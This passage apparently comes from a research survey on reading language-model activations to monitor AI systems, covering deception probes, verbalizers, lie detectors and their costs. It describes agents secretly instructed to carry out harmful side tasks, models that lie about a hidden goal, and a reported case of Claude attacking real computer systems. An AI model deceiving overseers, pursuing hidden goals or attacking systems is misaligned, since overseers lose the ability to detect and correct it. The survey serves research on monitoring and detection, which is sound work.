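If a verbalizer writes "the assistant may be misleading the user", there is no number to compare with a threshold. Forced choice provides one. The researcher asks whether the assistant is being deceptive or honest, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log P(deceptive | H, q) − log P(honest | H, q)

If the two answers have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, s is 0.69. If they have probabilities 0.002 and 0.04, s is −3.0. Both answers are unlikely in each case, so the verbalizer would probably have written something else, but the scores still rank the first response as more suspicious. Denamganaï cites StateWitness, a 2026 verbalizer for auditing reasoning models for deception, which uses the margin between two forced choices as its score.

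Zero is rarely a safe threshold for s, because verbalizers can be biased toward one answer, as the Qwen oracles are toward "No". A verbalizer therefore needs some labeled examples to set the threshold. It needs fewer than a probe does, because the examples have to determine only one number, while a linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation has 4,097 parameters.

Researchers can also apply forced choice to the target model's own answers, without a verbalizer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a lie detector in which the target model answers a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions. A classifier then receives 50 differences between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 across the models they tested, compared with 0.76 for a small neural network trained on the activations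 at the answer tokens. Researchers should therefore attribute a verbalizer's forced-choice score to the activations only if it is higher than the score from the target model's own forced-choice answers.

### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

Probes can do extremely well on the kind of deception they were trained to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes reached at least 0.998 on clean data for models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, about 0.44 above a classifier that used only word frequencies. A deployed monitor, however, will encounter forms of deception absent from its training data.

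Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve this with more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled for whether the model says something it believes to be false. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge shows that the statement is false.

They then tested probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After every tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and had the target model process both "Yes." and "No." as the reply. The probe scored the activations for each reply, and the monitor's score was the difference between the two. Taking the difference removes any tendency of the probe to score a transcript high or low regardless of the reply.

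Changing the question changes what the probe detects without new training, which gives the probe some of a verbalizer's flexibility. It also makes the probe somewhat sensitive to wording, as a verbalizer is. On the BashArena tests, where the runs are long, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms.

These are the AUROCs for the strongest probe and the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning:

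| Test | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The differences are small, so cost is a stronger reason than accuracy to use probes here. The comparison leaves out some strong commercial models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many of the requests.

Another experiment in *Telling FIBS* varies the model's internal state while keeping the text nearly the same. Two fine-tuned models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor has almost no basis for telling them apart. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand on data similar to its training set, it flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

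Separately fine-tuned models can differ in other ways that affect a probe's score, so one pair of models can't establish that the probe detects lying itself. But the probe was trained on other kinds of falsehood, so it is less likely to have relied on a peculiarity of these two models. The result also contradicts an earlier one by Cooney and colleagues, who, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals.

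The probe in this experiment was a small transformer, not a linear model. It combined activations from six layers and many tokens, so it had some of a verbalizer's computing power. But it could only produce one score, and it had no world knowledge from which to invent an answer.

### Identifying an activation and ruling out a false statement

Denamganaï argues that the way NLAs are trained leaves them poorly suited to monitoring. A monitor needs discrimination, the ability to tell which of several competing statements about one activation is true. Denamganaï distinguishes this from identification, the ability to tell which activation a description belongs to.

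Denamganaï models both NLA training and monitoring as games between a speaker, who sees the activation, and a listener, who receives a description of it. In NLA training, the listener is the reconstructor, and the score involves only one activation, so nothing rewards a description for ruling out a false alternative. In monitoring, the listener has to choose between statements that the speaker never saw. Even a yes-or-no question has this form, because the listener must choose between a statement and its negation.

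The main theoretical claim is that an NLA can be perfect at identification and close to useless at discrimination. Denamganaï states it in four versions, without proving any of them:

- There are cases where an NLA with the best possible reconstruction score identifies every activation but discriminates barely better than chance.
- If a small edit to a description can only slightly change the reconstruction, discrimination between nearly identical texts must be close to chance.
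- A description preserves the difference between true and false only to the extent that this difference helps reconstruction.
- Almost every NLA with the best possible score has the problem. (Denamganaï thinks this version is probably false, because truth and good reconstruction could go together.)

The second version comes with a formula. Suppose that the true description beats the false one by m on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The true description then wins with probability

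Φ(m/σ) ≤ 1/2 + m / (σ√(2π))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only a fraction w of the words differ, and the reconstruction changes smoothly with the wording, m can be at most proportional to w. In the experiment, the false descriptions differed from the originals in about 2 to 4 percent of their words. The true ones won 60.2 percent of the time, which in this formula corresponds to an average lead of only about a quarter of the noise.

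Measurements of the reconstructions show why the lead is so small. The original reconstruction misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angles are treated as distances on a flat surface, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees, which is only 0.06 degrees larger. This matches the average increase that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with a single false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, so the reconstruction score penalized harmless rewording far more than a false claim.

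The reconstructions are slightly sensitive to truth. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that the claim became false, the original beat the altered version 48 to 51 percent of the time in six versions of the test. The original beat false claims somewhat more often, although the margins of error overlap.

The scoring was also easier than real monitoring because it compared descriptions only within the same conversation, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each conversation. A deployed monitor usually has one threshold for all conversations.

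The experiment doesn't include a probe trained to distinguish the same pairs of statements, so it can't show directly that a probe would do better. The theoretical argument suggests it would, because a probe is trained only to separate the positive cases from the negative ones. Denamganaï also cites a comparison by Chalnev in which linear probes classified activations better than his verbalizer did.

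The argument applies much less to Activation Oracles, because a third of their training examples are yes-or-no questions with labelled answers. Denamganaï proposes adding similar supervision to NLA training through a term that rewards the models for preferring true statements to false alternatives.

### What each reading costs

A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,200 operations. A language model does about two operations per weight for each token it processes, so a verbalizer with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, 2 million times as many as the probe. Each reading also involves more than one token:

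| Method | Operations per reading | Compared with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,200 | 1 |
| Verbalizer, forced choice with a 30-token prompt | 480 billion | 59 million times |
| NLA, 500-token description | 8 trillion | 1 billion times |

These are rough estimates for a verbalizer of this size, and they leave out the compute used for attention and for the NLA's prompt. Forced choice takes much less compute than a written description because the verbalizer only processes the prompt and compares two possible next tokens.

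The more useful comparison is with the compute needed to run the target model. If that model also has 8 billion parameters, a probe at every token adds about one part in 2 million. A forced-choice reading at every token would take 30 times as much compute as running the target model, but a single reading per 1,000-token response would add only 3 percent. Verbalizers are therefore practical when the relevant token is known. When it isn't, sampling can easily miss a short sign of deception, while a probe can read every token.

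A probe and a verbalizer can also work in sequence. The probe could check every response with a loose threshold that flags 2 percent of them, and the verbalizer could then read one activation from each flagged response, adding 0.06 percent to the target model's compute. This would reduce false alarms only if the verbalizer doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe, which isn't guaranteed when both read the same activations.

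The probes in *Telling FIBS* take more compute than a simple linear probe because the target model has to process an added question. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its weights per token, so a question and reply totaling 20 tokens take about 680 billion operations, comparable to a forced choice with an 8-billion-parameter verbalizer. Text monitors still take far more compute, by orders of magnitude according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, because a separate large model has to read the transcript.

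Most of the work on a probe comes before it runs, in collecting and checking labels. That work is worthwhile for a property that a developer wants to monitor for months across all traffic, such as deception or reward hacking. The interpretability company Goodfire says it has built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. For a question that comes up once, querying a verbalizer takes less work than building a dataset.

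### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

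The team also wants to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, such as Claude's recent attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator has a few transcripts, time to check each lead and no fixed list of explanations, so compute and false alarms matter less than they do for a monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs this way to examine why Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian. Once an investigation has identified a relevant property, a developer can train a probe to detect it.

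## Explaining another model's activations

Nearly all of the verbalizers described so far started as copies of the target model. Patchscopes was an exception when it moved activations from a smaller model into a larger one. A copy is convenient because it already works with vectors of the right length and format. But running a copy takes a lot of compute when the target is large, and an auditor who distrusts a model may not want to rely on a copy of it to describe the activations. Researchers disagree about whether a copy also gives more accurate explanations, and why.

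### Training models to predict the results of interpretability experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models that explain themselves with models that explain another model. (This is a different group from the one behind PersonaQA.) In work first posted in November 2025, they fine-tuned verbalizers, which they call explainers, on three tasks:

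| What the explainer predicts | Example | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to | A direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" stands for city names | The direction and its layer |
| The effect of patching an activation | Does the answer to "Paris is the capital of" change if one activation comes from "Rome is the capital of"? | The sentence, the new activation, and where it goes |
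| The effect of removing some input | Does the answer to a multiple-choice question change without "Hint: The answer is B"? | The question and the hint |

The features come from sparse autoencoders, and their correct descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labels written by language models. For the other two tasks, the researchers ran the target model with and without the change and recorded its answers. The target model stayed fixed throughout.

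The next table shows how well different explainers described vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely a description matches the existing label. For whole activations, which have no labels, another model used the description to predict on which tokens the vector would be active, and the score is the correlation with the truth. Both scores are out of 100. The last column gives the similarity of the explainer's activations to the target's on the same text:

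| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a fitted map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a random initial map | 63.9 | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1 |
| Untrained SelfIE on the target | 40.1 | 43.3 | – |

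The explainers were trained only on features. On whole activations, untrained SelfIE scored twice as high as the trained Qwen model, although SelfIE had the advantage of using the best of five scales.

Training a model to explain itself also took less data. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 percent of the full set, Llama reached between 71 and 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the test. Qwen reached between 24 and 66 percent of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

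On the other two tasks, an answer counts as correct only if the explainer predicts both whether the target's output changes and what it will be:

| Task and target | Same model explains (%) | Other model explains (%) | Same model, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing a hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
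| Removing a hint, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Llama and Qwen each explained both themselves and the other model. In all four comparisons, a model explained itself better than the other model did, though the margin was between 7 and 10 points in three of them.

Performance on the patching task depends little on the activation. When Li and colleagues trained explainers without it, Qwen's score at explaining itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Each model still explained itself better than the other model explained it with the activation. So most of a model's advantage in explaining itself on this task can't come from reading the injected vector. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) argues more generally that accurate explanations of a model's behaviour may not require its activations.

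### Privileged access or a shared format

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can. The PersonaQA study tested a separate question, whether a description contains anything that black-box methods couldn't reveal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, attribute the advantage of using a copy of the target model to their shared representational space. The copy can use the target's vectors directly, while any other model first has to learn a translation. On this view, the advantage "follows from the architecture" and doesn't show that the model has a special way of inspecting itself. Singh and colleagues did not rerun the experiments.

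The feature results fit this interpretation well, because Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama have activations very similar to the target's and describe its features as well as the target does. The two versions of the 70B explainer differ only in how the map from the target's activations to the explainer's was initialized. Fitting the map beforehand on ordinary text, without explanations, raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. In a further test on the features of Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57 percent and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43 percent, so an explainer's ability to follow instructions can matter more than whether it is the same model as the target.

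The hint task has the largest gap, 25 points for Qwen. A shared format can't explain this gap, because the explainer receives no vector from the target. A copy of Qwen probably does well because it tends to give the same answers as Qwen, so it can answer the question itself and report that answer, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility, called self-simulation, in connection with earlier work on models that predict their own behaviour. They accept that it involves privileged access, but they reserve "introspection" for cases where a model represents its internal states as its own. Using hidden states isn't enough to count as introspection, because every computation in a language model uses them, including classifying the sentiment of a review.

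Experiments by Singh and colleagues show that self-reports can easily look more impressive than they are. In one earlier test, models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A linear probe that received only the input's token embeddings did as well or better. In another, models had to report whether a researcher had added a vector to their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. With one wording of the test, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40 percent of the real injections as injections and 38 percent as manipulations of the prompt. The model seems to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

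A rotated copy of the target could separate the effect of a shared activation format from other advantages of being a copy. Rotating the residual stream and its matrices together doesn't change a model's behaviour, so this copy would have the same knowledge and habits as the target, but its activations would point in different directions. If it described the target's features much worse than an ordinary copy given the same training, with no adapter to undo the rotation, the ordinary copy's advantage would come from the shared format. The two copies should do equally well on the hint task.

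The opposite test keeps the format nearly constant and changes the behaviour. For example, two fine-tuned versions of one model might use hints differently, and each could be trained to explain both. If only the format matters, each should explain the other just as well as it explains itself.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) compares a model's explanations of its own current behaviour with those of a second model trained to explain the first. The second model scored 78.5 percent, less than the first model scored on itself. Its explanations also fit its own behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to explain, which suggests that it was partly describing itself.

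Other comparisons give mixed results on whether a model is better than other models at predicting or explaining its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from different models did, even when those models were stronger. Neither study injected activations, so the results are more relevant to self-knowledge than to the choice of a verbalizer.

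### Adapters that let one decoder read several models

If the difficulty is mainly format, a good enough translation should let an outside model read activations about as well as a copy of the target model does. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests this with its method, UAV, which later served as a baseline for AVPO. The paper calls the target model the donor and the verbalizer the decoder.

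An adapter turns one activation from the donor into a series of soft tokens, which are vectors in the place of word embeddings that need not match any actual word. The decoder receives these followed by a question. Training has two stages:

1. The decoder stays frozen while the adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which the decoder can reconstruct the donor's input text up to that position.
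2. The adapter and a LoRA in the decoder train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about the input.

Each donor and each layer needs its own adapter, which has 241 million parameters by default. For a new donor, one can keep the LoRA from an earlier donor and train only the adapter, which the paper calls adapter-only transfer.

The evaluation covers classification, such as naming a text's topic, retrieval of facts, such as a person's profession, and short summaries. These are results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, measured with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference (higher is better, and poor answers can score below zero):

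| Method and decoder | Classification | Facts | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B, adapter-only transfer | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| SelfIE, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.006 | −0.285 | −0.005 | −0.136 |

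Qwen3-4B is from a different family than Llama and has half as many parameters, but it explains Llama's activations almost as well as Llama does. It also scored 0.377 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. A small decoder takes less compute to train, with a 4B decoder using 14.3 GPU hours per epoch over both stages, compared with 33.6 for a 12B model that explains its own activations.

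This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a verbalizer has to be a copy of the target model. It suggests that Qwen did so badly on Llama's whole activations in the earlier experiment because it had never learned to translate them. But all of UAV's questions are about the input text, and the first stage of its training is text inversion. These tests don't cover information that only the target has, such as a secret word learned in fine-tuning, and an outside decoder might still miss it.

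To find out what each part contributes, the UAV researchers removed or disabled one part at a time:

- The untrained decoder without an adapter did poorly, especially on facts, and a random adapter didn't help.
- The adapter from the first stage, with the untrained decoder, gave a modest improvement.
- The trained decoder without any activation did much better on classification but remained weak on facts and summaries.
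- The complete system did best on facts and summaries.

So the decoder mostly learns from training what kind of answer to give, and the adapter supplies the details of the particular text. The third result is also a reason to be cautious about classification scores, since a decoder can get much of its score by learning which answers are common.

A simpler adapter may be enough for directions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lets an existing verbalizer describe another model's sparse-autoencoder features through an affine map, f(h) = Ah + c, fitted to align the two models' activations. A feature is a direction v that can be added to an activation, so the method passes on the change that v causes in the map's output:

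f(h + v) − f(h) = Av

The constant c drops out, and the new model needs no labelled features of its own.

### Answering questions about an unfinished image

The target doesn't have to be a language model. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a verbalizer for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text prompts. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, here 28, until a clear image remains. Inside the model, a sequence of about a thousand vectors represents patches of the image.

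Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) consists of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small convolutional network that condenses the patch vectors into 64 vectors of the size Llama expects. These replace the activations at 64 placeholder tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, on half a million generated images with five questions each. Two of the questions are about something the prompt specifies, and three are about something it leaves open, such as what colour the letter will be when the prompt is "capital letter a".

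A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether each answer was consistent with the final image, on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new generations. At every step, the oracle with the correct activations beat the oracle with no activations, the oracle with activations from the wrong image, and a vision-language model that saw a preview of the image decoded at that step. Its lead over the vision-language model was widest at step 6, when the preview is still blurred.

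This shows that the activations contain information about the final image that the vision model couldn't get from the preview. Some of that information may come from the prompt, which the oracle can partly recover from the activations but the vision model never receives. A prompt often makes a colour or a material easy to guess, so giving the vision model both the preview and the prompt would be a fairer comparison.

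Accuracy on what the prompt specifies stays about the same from step 6 to step 21, while accuracy on the rest tends to rise:

| When the oracle can read it | Properties |
|---|---|
| Mostly by step 6 | Layout, which objects are present, lighting, viewpoint |
| Large gain between steps 6 and 13 | Material, colour |
| Large gain between steps 13 and 21 | Number of objects |

Textures and details of clothing and hair also become much easier to read at later steps. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that low accuracy at an early step may mean that the model hasn't determined a property yet, or only that the oracle can't read it.

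They also tested whether the oracle's readings correspond to something the image model uses. They took two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red door in one and a blue door in the other, and used the oracle's gradients at step 6 to rank 1,375 components of the image model by their effect on the oracle's answer. They then replaced the outputs of the top components in one generation with those from the other. Swapping four components changed the attribute in the final image in 56 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for components chosen with the vision model's gradients and 8 percent for random ones. With 32 components, the rates were 86, 60 and 13 percent.

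The oracle's gradients can also steer the image model. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter in the image model so that the oracle would output a chosen answer at step 6, such as "the picture is a pencil drawing". Under the strictest limit on how much the image could otherwise change, this produced the intended attribute 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. Under the loosest limit, the rates were 81 and 76 percent. All these figures come from one image model, and the researchers did not check the language model's judgements against human ones.
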